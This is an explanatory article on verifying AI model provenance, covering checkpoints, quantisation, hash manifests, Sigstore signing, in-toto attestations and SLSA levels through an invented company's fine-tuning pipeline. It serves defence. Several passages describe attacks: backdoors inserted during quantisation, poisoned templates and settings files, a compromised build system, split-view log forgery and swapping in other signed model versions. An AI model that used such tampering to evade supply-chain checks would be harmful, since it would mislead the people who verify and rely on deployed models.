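# Verifying the Provenance of AI Models from Training through Evaluation to Release

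## What a claim about a model's origin contains

The provenance of an AI model is the record of where it came from and how its makers produced it. A full record covers the data, code and earlier models used in training, the training runs, the tests that followed, and the steps that turned the result into a product. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) distinguishes data provenance, the history of a dataset from its source through every later change, from model provenance, which also includes the model's architecture, versions, settings and computing environment. Lineage is narrower and covers only the earlier models and datasets that a model descends from. A company that builds on someone else's model needs the provenance record to judge what it may be inheriting. A customer needs it to know whether the published safety tests apply to the model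 they are using.

### From training data to a served system

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units, and together the weights determine how the model responds to a given input. Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through the network over weeks or months to produce a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific body of material, such as good answers written by people or pairs of answers ranked by preference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes these stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

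During a long training run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to disk at intervals, partly so that a crash does not erase all their progress. Evaluation means testing one or more checkpoints for ability and safety. The results go to an approver, the person or committee who decides whether the model moves to the next stage. Quantisation then stores each weight in fewer bits, often 8 instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory and costs less to run. Serving means running the model on computers that answer users' requests, commonly through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send text to the model and get text back. Users reach the weights only through this served system, which also includes prompts, filters, routing rules and a particular numerical format.

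Each of these steps takes in files and produces files, which engineers call artefacts. A quantised copy is a new artefact even if nobody renames it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, give the example of a checkpoint of Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, which keeps its name after compression although its numerical behaviour has changed. Researchers disagree about how much the change matters. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, held that the lost precision is too small to cause wrong predictions, while Cesarano and Monperrus think it can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning or sit close to a decision boundary. Both papers still treat the compressed file as a separate object, and the Google team asks for a separate record of how it was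 made.

### Why the finished file does not show its history

Anyone who downloads a model's weight file can read every weight and the names and shapes of the network's layers. The file doesn't list the training documents. Some file formats have room for a descriptive label, but anyone who can write the file can put whatever they want in that label.

The arithmetic of training explains the silence. In its simplest form, each training step takes a small batch of examples, works out the gradient $g$ (the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the error on that batch worse), and shifts the weights a little the opposite way. After $T$ steps the weights are

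$$w_T = w_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point and $\eta$ the size of a step. The file holds only $w_T$. A total does not determine the terms that went into it, any more than a bank balance determines the purchases, and here even the opening balance is missing.

Ordinary software avoids this problem because a second party can compile the source code again and compare the two programs bit by bit. With large training runs, that comparison usually fails even if everyone is honest. Chips add numbers in varying order, and because of rounding, the order affects the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Such differences compound over millions of steps, so that, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end in different weights. A digest, which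 is a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that two people hold the same file, but not how the file was made. They argue that the log kept during the run is the only authoritative account of that. The log can't be reconstructed later if nobody kept it at the time.

Inspecting a model can provide some evidence of its origin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists techniques for inferring a model's heritage and describes them as often informative but open to circumvention. At best, these techniques point to a model's probable parent, but they don't establish the rest of its history.

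### Four questions in one claim

Most of what an outsider knows about a model's past comes from somebody's statement. A typical one is "This is our own fine-tune of an open base model, and it passed our safety tests." This statement at least partly answers four questions: which inputs went in, which process somebody ran on them, which exact model the testers evaluated, and whether that model is the one now being served.

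The claim about inputs comes from whoever assembled the training material, whether that is a dataset supplier, the maker of a base model, or the team that did the fine-tuning. Downstream developers, copyright holders and regulators rely on it. These claims tend to be coarse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the training data by category (public web data up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, contractors' work, conversations from users who opted in, and material generated in-house). Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) points out that this does not give the public a corpus to search.

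Claims about process concern the order of the training runs, the code, the settings and the filtering. The people who operated the machines make these claims, and they may work for another company. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, an Intel Labs design for recording a model's whole life cycle, warn that a firm hired to train a model can cut its costs by shortening or skipping steps. The client relies on the firm's claims, as does anyone who uses them to predict how the model will behave. For example, someone might argue that a model has had no incentive to disguise its written reasoning because nobody rewarded or penalised that reasoning in training.

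Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, group inputs and process together as "training claims", which range from dataset versions to random seeds and chip driver versions. They distinguish these from "release claims", which cover what a file is and how a recipient may safely use it, and include a summary of its tests. They object that developers rarely bind either kind of claim cryptographically to the artefact it describes, so a true claim about one file can end up attached to another. *AIBoMGen* (2026) raises a different concern, that providers report on themselves, and proposes a neutral platform that records each training run as it happens.

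The approver depends almost entirely on the evaluators, in-house or external, to state which model they tested. This is hard to state exactly because development continues during testing. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several checkpoints (which it calls "snapshots"), some with safety training and some without, and found that they had different strengths. It included every checkpoint's scores in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, and many of the tests reported there measure whichever checkpoint did best. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating risk, but it means that a score in the assessment may not belong to the model that was released. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer set the safety level for that release, working from one team's report and another team's critique.

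Whoever operates the servers, either the developer or a hosting company with its own settings, makes the remaining claim, which is about the served system. Users and businesses that build on the API rely on this claim, mostly without seeing it in writing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting providers and found none that met its full test for connecting a published safety evaluation to the system in use. Some of the thirteen may well document the connection internally. But Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, describes a gap that better documentation would not close, because developers evaluate the model at full precision, then compress it and rarely test it again.

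### How claims fail

Even well-staffed laboratories make honest errors in training models and in reporting how they trained them. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test made of abstract puzzles. It later corrected the system card to say that the training data had also included the public test set, and replaced a chart of scores on that set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained the model on. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 went along with dangerous requests, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company largely fixed this by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, reached the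 reward function, the part of the training software that scores a model's output. The fault affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A process record written from the intended settings would have been wrong for all three models, and its signature would still have verified.

A claim can be incomplete even if everything it states is true. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of test items in the company's internal hallucination benchmark. Spoczynski and colleagues expect some producers to omit dependencies deliberately to avoid regulation, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to withhold details to protect trade secrets.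 An omission is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and it is no evidence of a clean history either. If a supplier does not mention training on another company's model, the reader still does not know whether it did.

Substitution attaches a true statement about one artefact to a different one. In 2025 Meta faced reports that it had published benchmark scores for Llama 4 from an internal version instead of the one it released. Meta denied this, but according to Forlini, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later conceded that the company had "fudged" the results. Substitution need not involve the weights. When OpenAI launched Astra, it raised an older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then said it was considering restoring the lower score, because the higher one came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. A substitution can also be an honest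 error, and the two categories often overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview credited that model with a quotation that Opus 4.6 had produced, and the company removed it the day after publication. A verifier (anyone who checks a provenance claim) sees the mismatch first and may never learn the reason for it.

Deliberate tampering differs from honest error in that an adversary is trying to defeat the check itself. The adversary may alter an artefact, for example by poisoning training data, or forge the provenance record. Early in 2026, attackers broke into the automated build system of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many applications use to call language models, and published a version that stole cloud credentials. Careful proofreading, which catches many honest errors, would not have prevented this. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude from the attack that a compromised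 build system can publish malicious code under valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce it.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a company called Marlow wants to sell a customer service assistant. It cannot afford pretraining, so it starts from a base model that another company, Tern, offers for download.

| Stage | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside base model | Tern | 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, about 140 GB |
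| First fine-tuning run | Marlow's training team | A model that follows instructions |
| Second fine-tuning run | Marlow's training team | A model trained on ranked answers to refuse harmful requests |
| Choice of candidates | Marlow's training team | Three checkpoints from the second run: candidates 1, 2 and 3 |
| Evaluation | Marlow's safety team | A test report on candidate 3 |
| 8-bit conversion | Marlow's deployment team | A compressed file of about 70 GB |
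| Hosted API | A cloud company | The served system |

Marlow's approver is an executive who did none of this work. The approver has Tern's public description of the base model, the dataset lists and logs from both fine-tuning runs, the safety team's report, and a note from the deployment team that the conversion finished without errors. The approver can also send the model questions through a test account on the API.

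Marlow cannot see Tern's pretraining data or code, and does not know whether Tern trained its model partly on a third company's outputs. Nobody at Marlow has this information, so an internal investigation would not uncover it. Marlow created the other gaps itself. The approver did not watch the runs and cannot tell whether the logs match what the machines did. No one has tested the 8-bit file. The cloud company has confirmed only by email that it loaded the right model. The safety report identifies its subject only as "candidate 3", a folder name that anyone on the training team could later have given to a different file.

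## Identifying the exact model with hashes and signatures

When a name is ambiguous, like Marlow's "candidate 3", the usual solution is to identify each file by its digest, which a program computes with a cryptographic hash function. Anyone who later receives a file under the same name can run the same function and compare the two digests.

### What a digest is

A hash function takes input of any length and returns a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for models, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, but changing one bit of a 140 GB file gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. The method works because nobody knows a practical way to find two files that do. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) calls this property collision resistance.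 It also lists preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest.

Functions such as SHA-256 cut the input into blocks and mix them one after another into a running value, and the final value is the digest. Each step needs the result of the step before, so several processors can't share the work. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing every block separately, then hashing the digests in pairs and repeating until one digest, the root, is left. If one block changes, the computer only has to redo the digests on the path from that block to the root.

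### From many files to one identity

A downloaded model is a folder of files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, recommends splitting weights into chunks of around 20 GB, so Marlow's candidate would probably have about seven weight files. The folder also holds a configuration file, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads) and a template for formatting conversations.

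Marlow could sign each file separately, but then someone could combine signed files from different versions and every one would still pass. A single signature over one large package has a different drawback, which is that Marlow would have to sign all 140 GB again after editing a configuration file. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a list instead:

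1. Hash every file. For very large files, hash portions (shards) separately, so that several processors can work at once.
2. Write each file's path and digest into a list, the manifest.
3. Put the manifest into a standard order and layout, so that the same contents always give the same bytes. At this point the signer can also compute one root hash over the whole list.
4. Sign the manifest.

In outline, for files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ at paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a hash function $H$,

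$$d_i = H(f_i), \qquad M = [(p_1,d_1),\dots,(p_n,d_n)], \qquad r = H(M)$$

Changing any file changes its digest $d_i$, and therefore the manifest $M$ and the root hash $r$. Marlow's safety team could write $r$ in its report instead of "candidate 3".

The signer and the verifier have to split the files the same way. Hashing in 1 GB shards, the default size given in Sigstore's *Releases*, would produce about 140 digests for Marlow's model, while hashing whole files would produce about ten. The two manifests would differ even though the model is the same. Since version 0.3.1, the software has detected the signer's settings automatically.

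### How a signature works

A digest does not show who created it, so an attacker who can replace the model on a download site can also replace the digest printed beside it. A digital signature prevents this by tying the manifest to someone who holds a secret key.

The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps and a public key that anyone may have. It computes the signature $s$ from the private key and the manifest's digest, and anyone can test the result with the public key:

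$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, H(M)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, H(M),\, s) = \text{true or false}$$

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce an $s$ that passes. Changing a single character of the manifest makes the test return false. The signature step is quick because it works on a digest of a few dozen bytes, so nearly all the computing time goes into hashing the files.

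The verifier still has to know whose public key it is. They usually learn this from a certificate, a short document that names the key's owner and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority.

### The OpenSSF format and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025), published that June, describes the file format. The signature is stored in a separate file alongside the model, so signing does not require altering or repackaging the weights. The file has three layers. The innermost is a statement containing the manifest, written in the standard in-toto format. A signing envelope holds this statement and the signature. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds whatever the verifier needs to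 check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

The format works with ordinary keys and certificates, but its makers recommend Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and public services for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes signing as part of the training workflow. In Marlow's case, an engineer would log in through an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or the training software would use an automated identity. The login service returns a token that confirms who logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts the token and issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest, records the event in a public log called Rekor, and stores proof of the log entry in the bundle. Sigstore's developers call this "keyless" signing,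 although it does use a key, because nobody has to manage that key.

The time in the log entry makes such a short-lived certificate usable, because a customer who checks the model a year later can see that it was signed while the certificate was still valid.

Rekor is a transparency log: its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The operator arranges the entries as the blocks of a Merkle tree and publishes a signed copy of the root. If the log has eight entries and Marlow's is the third, the operator can prove that it is there by supplying three digests: the digest of entry 4, the combined digest of entries 1 and 2, and the combined digest of entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes Marlow's entry, combines the result with these three digests in the right order, and checks that the final digest matches the published root. For a log with a billion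 entries, the same proof needs only about 30 digests. A similar proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one.

This openness does not completely rule out split-view attacks, in which an attacker gives different versions to different users, although Google (2025) wrote that it does. A dishonest opercould maintain two logs and show each to different people, who would be deceived until some of them compared roots. The log also accepts any entry with a valid certificate, including one from a thief who has taken over an engineer's account, and the theft is visible only to someone who checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) therefore tells signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. The tool for doing this was still in development when that version came out in October 2025.

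### What the verifier checks

The verifier begins by deciding who ought to have signed. The software can't supply this, and asks for the expected identity and login service. For its Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives an IBM email address and IBM's own login service. The checks then run as follows:

1. The certificate comes from the right authority and names the expected identity.
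2. The log contains the signing event, at a time when the certificate was valid.
3. The signature matches the manifest.
4. The digest of every file on disk, computed afresh, matches the one in the manifest.

A single mismatch makes a model fail verification. When Red Hat signed a small Granite model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, verification failed even though every weight was intact.

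The checking software can have bugs. In version 1.0, the command-line tool reported success even when verification had failed, so an automated pipeline relying on it would have let any model through. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A later version added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient when the folder contains stray notes, but it also lets a folder containing unsigned files pass verification.

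CoSAI advises verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that another program with access to the same disk can alter the files after the first check. On the serving platform in that study, restarting only the model server does not repeat the download or any check attached to it.

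### Long-lived keys and company certificates

| Method | What the signer has to protect | What the verifier has to know | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | A private key, often for years | The public key | Valid signatures until users stop trusting the key |
| Company certificate | The private key behind the certificate | The company's certificate or its authority | Valid signatures until the company withdraws the certificate |
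| Sigstore | A login account or automated workflow | The expected identity and login service | Valid signatures, each with a public log entry, until the owner regains control |

Google recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer does not want to store keys and replace them after a leak. A large company that already manages certificates has less to gain from Sigstore. Kliukovkin adds that computers cut off from the internet need keys or certificates, because keyless verification has to reach the public services. The OpenSSF software also works with hardware devices that hold the private key, and with private copies of Sigstore. A private copy would suit a developer who doesn't want the signing of an unreleased model to appear in a public log.

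NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* demonstrates the company-certificate method on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is the same size as Marlow's model. The customer looks up the exact version, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then runs the check. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an attacker who controlled it could replace them together. A careful customer would therefore save the certificate once and reuse it for later checks.

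### The cost for a 140 GB model

An early table in Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023) lists 2.1 seconds to sign a 14 GB model and 1.8 seconds to verify it. Marlow's model is ten times that size, so signing it would take about 21 seconds. This estimate is optimistic for many machines because it implies reading almost 7 GB per second, and the table doesn't specify the hardware. Scaling by size is also imprecise, since an 8 KB model took a full second.

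Kliukovkin's newer timings, from July 2026, use test files of exactly 140 GB on a cloud machine with a much slower disk (125 MiB per second). A plain download took 2,220 seconds, or 37 minutes. Computing SHA-256 digests while the data arrived changed this by less than 0.1%. Computing them in a separate pass afterwards raised the total to 3,407 seconds, because the machine had to read everything back from the disk. The extra 20 minutes hardly matter to Marlow's training team, which signs a model once, but they matter a good deal to a cloud company that starts new copies whenever traffic rises. The timings leave out the signature check itself, which takes the same time regardless of the model's size.

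The processor can also limit hashing speed. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor (CPU) takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash a model of only 1.6 billion weights. Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it, using Merkle trees to run thousands of small computations in parallel. Its fastest tree-based design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. Sentry can also check weights that go straight from storage into GPU memory, which a check on the CPU would miss. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights, and the tests used a GPU with 48 GB of memory, so the results don't directly apply to models that need several such GPUs.

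### Why a converted model needs a new signature

A digest depends on a file's bytes, not on the model's behaviour. When Marlow's deployment team converts the model to 8 bits, the digests of all the weight files change. Changing the file format also changes the digests, even if every weight keeps its value. So does joining seven weight files into one or combining the weights of two models. CoSAI therefore asks for a new signature after every retraining, fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model on another's outputs) or quantisation. Tern's signature covers only the files that Tern published, not the files that Marlow made from them.

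Marlow can also sign the 8-bit file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) argue in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature would not connect the file to the original. Whoever does the conversion could insert a backdoor and sign the result, and the signature would still be valid. To establish the connection, someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare digests.

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could repeat the conversions that produced the compressed models people download most. They started with the 200 most popular Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Of these, 198 qualified. For 148, an outsider could in principle obtain the original weights and any calibration data. None of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion,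 so none met the researchers' standard for repeating it.

That zero reflects missing records, and many of the files may well be reproducible. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two settings that the published descriptions left out and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a standard PC processor. One setting was the exact format chosen for each block of weights. The other controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes $a \times b + c$. This small rounding difference can change the scale the software picks for a group of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

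Marlow's case is easier than most because the plain 8-bit format in llama.cpp does not normally search for a best scale. In one test, Liu and Tsai got identical 8-bit files from an Apple chip and a PC processor. In another, with an earlier version of the program, one block of weights differed because the two processors wrote different codes for the same zeros. Repeated runs of the same program on the same machine always gave the same result. If Marlow used llama.cpp and kept the program and its settings, a second employee could rerun the conversion and expect the same digest.

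### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files match a manifest and that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed that manifest. A log entry shows the latest date the signing could have happened. CoSAI states that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A signature also does not show how the model was trained, which requires separate records. A signer can attach further claims, such as a test score, but the verifier then has to decide whether to believe the signer.

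If Marlow signs the model only on publication, an insider could have altered it at any time since the end of training, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore wants one signature as soon as the model exists and another on publication. Google's guarantee to users holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Some signers sign only the model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files, which people often change or add after signing. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper finds that this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable.

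Checking a signature also doesn't distinguish between models from the same signer. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed version, or a different model from the same company, and the check will pass. Marlow could have this problem even without an attacker. If the training team signs candidates 1, 2 and 3, all three signatures are valid, so the approver still needs the digest of the candidate the safety team tested. Kliukovkin's proposed design lets an operator specify the expected digest, and also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version against the signed statement.

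### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has the clearest record of signing models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and marks each with a "Signed" badge. Some of these models come from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match what Meta released. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat signs the packaged models in its registry with a long-lived product key.

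OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) counts Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted the format, but it describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Uploaders need no extra step to sign, but the signature is tied to an account rather than a training process. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes the same weakness in registries that sign ordinary software, where a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

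Hugging Face relies mainly on scanning uploads. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the site checks for malware, unsafe files in Python's pickle format (which can run code when opened), and leaked passwords and keys. Of the hubs the paper compared, only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures. These scans can catch dangerous code, but they don't identify the publisher or detect an undisclosed change to the weights.

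None of these organisations reports what share of all hosted models is signed. Signature checking also lags behind signing. In July 2026 Kliukovkin found that enforcement of signature checks when a server downloads a model was still manual, and a proposal to build it into KServe, a widely used open-source serving platform, was under review.

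## Recording how each stage produced its output

With a signed copy of candidate 3, Marlow's approver can confirm which files the safety team tested, but not how the training team made them. Confirming that requires a separate record of each stage's inputs and actions, made during the work. A digest links each record to the stage's output.

### The in-toto statement

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, which it identifies by digest. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security specification from OpenSSF, contrasts this with signing a file directly. A direct signature carries only one meaning, which the signer and verifier have to agree on beforehand. With direct signatures, Marlow would need one key to mean "we trained this" and another to mean "we tested this". An attestation's text states the claim, so one key can sign any number of different claims.

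SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has four fields:

- `_type` gives the version of the statement format.
- `subject` lists one or more artefacts, each with its digest and, optionally, a name.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claims that follow, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan.
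- `predicate` contains the claims themselves.

The signature is in an envelope outside the statement. Verifiers match the subject only by digest, so giving the folder name "candidate 3" to another model doesn't transfer the record to it. A subject may carry digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one is enough, even if it's an outdated function that attackers can defeat. The statement's producer and verifier therefore have to agree on which functions they accept.

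The in-toto project maintains a set of vetted predicate types for common uses. SLSA recommends creating a new one if none fits. Marlow would probably have to do this, since a fine-tuning run has inputs and settings that ordinary software doesn't.

### A record of Marlow's second fine-tuning run

The following attestation covers candidate 3. The digests are shortened, and the statement is shown as readable text, whereas a real envelope stores it encoded. A real file would also have web-style identifiers in the two type fields.

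```json
{
  "payload": {
    "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
    "subject": [{
      "name": "candidate-3",
      "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c...41ab"}
    }],
    "predicateType": "Marlow fine-tuning record v1",
    "predicate": {
      "startedFrom": {"name": "run-1-final", "sha256": "51d0...c7e2"},
      "data": {"name": "ranked-answers-v4", "sha256": "c83e...09f5",
               "sampling": "48,000 pairs, each used once"},
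      "code": {"gitCommit": "7be1...30d4"},
      "environment": {"containerImage": "sha256:e6a9...5b18"},
      "settings": {"learningRate": 5e-7, "batchSize": 64, "seed": 1207},
      "hardware": {"gpus": "32 x H100", "toolchain": "CUDA 12.8"},
      "run": {"started": "2026-09-14T08:02Z",
              "finished": "2026-09-14T11:47Z",
              "step": 750, "restarts": 1, "logSha256": "0d77...e2c6"}
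    }
  },
  "signatures": [{"keyid": "marlow-training-platform", "sig": "MEUC..."}]
}
```

The digest under `subject` is the root hash over the whole model folder. The `predicateType` lets a verifier's software know which fields to expect. Most of the predicate follows the six training claims that Tan and colleagues propose:

| Training claim | What it covers | Marlow's field |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset identifiers, versions or digests, and the rule for sampling from them | `data` |
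| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and the exact code version | `code` |
| Dependencies and environment | Lists of installed packages, the digest of the container image, versions of critical libraries | `environment` |
| Hyperparameter summary | Optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds | `settings` |
| Compute context | Type of chip, versions of drivers and tools | `hardware` |
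| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the training log, digests of the outputs | `run` and `subject` |

A container image is a packaged copy of the software that surrounds the training code, and the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. With 48,000 answer pairs in batches of 64, one pass through the data takes 750 steps, so a reader can tell from the record that candidate 3 is the last checkpoint of the run. Candidates 1 and 2 would have their own records with lower step counts.

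None of the six claims explicitly covers the parent model. This is the most important input for a fine-tuned model, so Marlow's record adds it as `startedFrom`. The digest there should match the subject of the record for the first fine-tuning run, and that record should give the digest of Tern's files.

Tan and colleagues would include only hashes of the seeds and hardware details, presumably so that a developer can commit to the values without publishing them. But hashing hides little when there are few possible values. For example, a competitor could quickly hash the name of every AI chip on the market and see which result matches. Marlow could prevent this by adding a long random number to each value before hashing it and giving that number only to an auditor.

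A verifier can test some of these fields but has to take others on trust. Anyone who holds the dataset can recompute its digest. The log's digest lets a later investigator confirm that they have the original log, although the log might be wrong. No file from Marlow will prove that the learning rate was 5e-7 or that the run restarted only once. How much a verifier can trust those fields depends on who recorded them and whether they could have recorded different values.

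### Claims that travel with a release

Training claims describe how an artefact came about. Someone deciding whether to load it into their own systems has more immediate concerns, such as whether opening the file will run hidden code. Tan and colleagues list six release claims for this purpose:

- the artefact's identity, meaning its name, version and digest, and optionally who signed it
- guarantees about the file format, including a list of unsafe formats (such as Python's pickle) that the release doesn't contain
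- a declaration of any custom code, converters or loaders that come with the weights
- results of scans for malware, unsafe files and vulnerable packages, with the versions of the scanning tools
- a summary of evaluations and security checks, with their digests
- the permissions that the model needs when it runs, such as network, file or GPU access

The evaluation summary covers only basic checks that the model works and hasn't got worse. Marlow's safety report would go well beyond it. The permissions are useful because a file of weights doesn't need internet access, and an operator who knows this can block that access.

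Marlow's release claims apply to the 8-bit file, since that is the file the cloud company will load. The fine-tuning record doesn't cover that file, which has a different digest, so the deployment team must write another attestation. Its subject is the 8-bit file, its input is candidate 3, and its claims include the version and settings of the conversion program.

Tan and colleagues propose signing the training claims as in-toto attestations through Sigstore and writing the release claims as a bill of materials. An automated gate would check both before admitting the artefact. Their four-page position paper includes a plan for testing the design but no results yet.

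### SLSA's build levels

Whoever signs Marlow's record could have typed in whatever they liked. SLSA deals with this problem for ordinary software, where a "build" turns source code into a finished program. Its build provenance is an in-toto predicate that identifies the platform that ran the build, the kind of process, the parameters that a user supplied, and the files that the build fetched. It can also include start and end times and point to logs. The build levels measure how hard the record would be to falsify. Version 1.2 has these:

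| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A consistent process, and a record that the platform generates automatically and that identifies the output by digest. The record may be incomplete and unsigned. | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform, not somebody's workstation, which generates and signs the record itself | Changes after the build, and casual forgery |
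| Build L3 | A platform that isolates each run from every other, keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps, and lists all the parameters that users supplied | Changes during the build by insiders, other customers or people with stolen passwords |

If a Marlow engineer fills in the record by hand after the run, the record doesn't reach even Level 1. If the training platform generates it, Marlow gets a reliable defence against mix-ups but not against fraud, since SLSA describes Level 1 records as trivial to forge. At Level 2 a forger has to attack the platform, though according to SLSA this may be easy. Level 2 mainly deters people who would lose their jobs or face prosecution if caught.

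Level 3 is the hardest for Marlow to meet. The engineers who write the training code must have no way to reach the signing key or alter the fields that the platform fills in, but in a small company the same three or four people often write that code and administer the machines it runs on. Under SLSA, a platform includes its staff as well as its hardware and software, so a verifier who accepts the record has to trust those people too. Some processors can sign a report of the program they are running, which reduces how much the verifier has to take on trust.

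Readers can infer little about a producer's intentions from a high SLSA level, because SLSA explicitly does not address organisations that set out to make harmful software. A level also applies to one build and not to its inputs, so Marlow could reach Level 3 for both fine-tuning runs while knowing nothing about how Tern trained the base model. The designers chose this deliberately, because if every input had to reach the same level, the whole industry would have to start from the bottom of the supply chain, with each producer waiting for its suppliers.

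Tern might agree to have its record checked even if it won't publish it. SLSA defines a verification summary for such cases. A verifier checks the private record against a stated policy and signs an attestation containing the model's digest, the policy, the result and the level reached. Marlow would see only this summary. This is a reasonable compromise when a supplier has trade secrets, as long as the customer trusts the verifier. SLSA warns that a summary offers no protection if somebody has compromised the verifier.

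### Where training fits the levels badly

SLSA allows any kind of artefact, including model weights, but it describes a build as a short job that starts from fixed inputs, runs in a fresh environment and produces an output. Marlow's second fine-tuning run, which took under four hours, comes fairly close to this, but Tern's pretraining run lasted for weeks and would not fit.

During a run that long, people lower the learning rate when the error jumps, skip a batch of corrupted text, or replace a faulty machine. At SLSA Level 3, a platform may not open services that allow outside influence on a build unless it records every such interaction among the build's parameters. SLSA expects users to set those parameters when they start the build, and it advises platforms to keep them few and simple so that verifiers know what to expect. A list of eighty manual adjustments made mid-run would satisfy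 the recording rule, but hardly anyone could tell from it whether the run had gone as it should.

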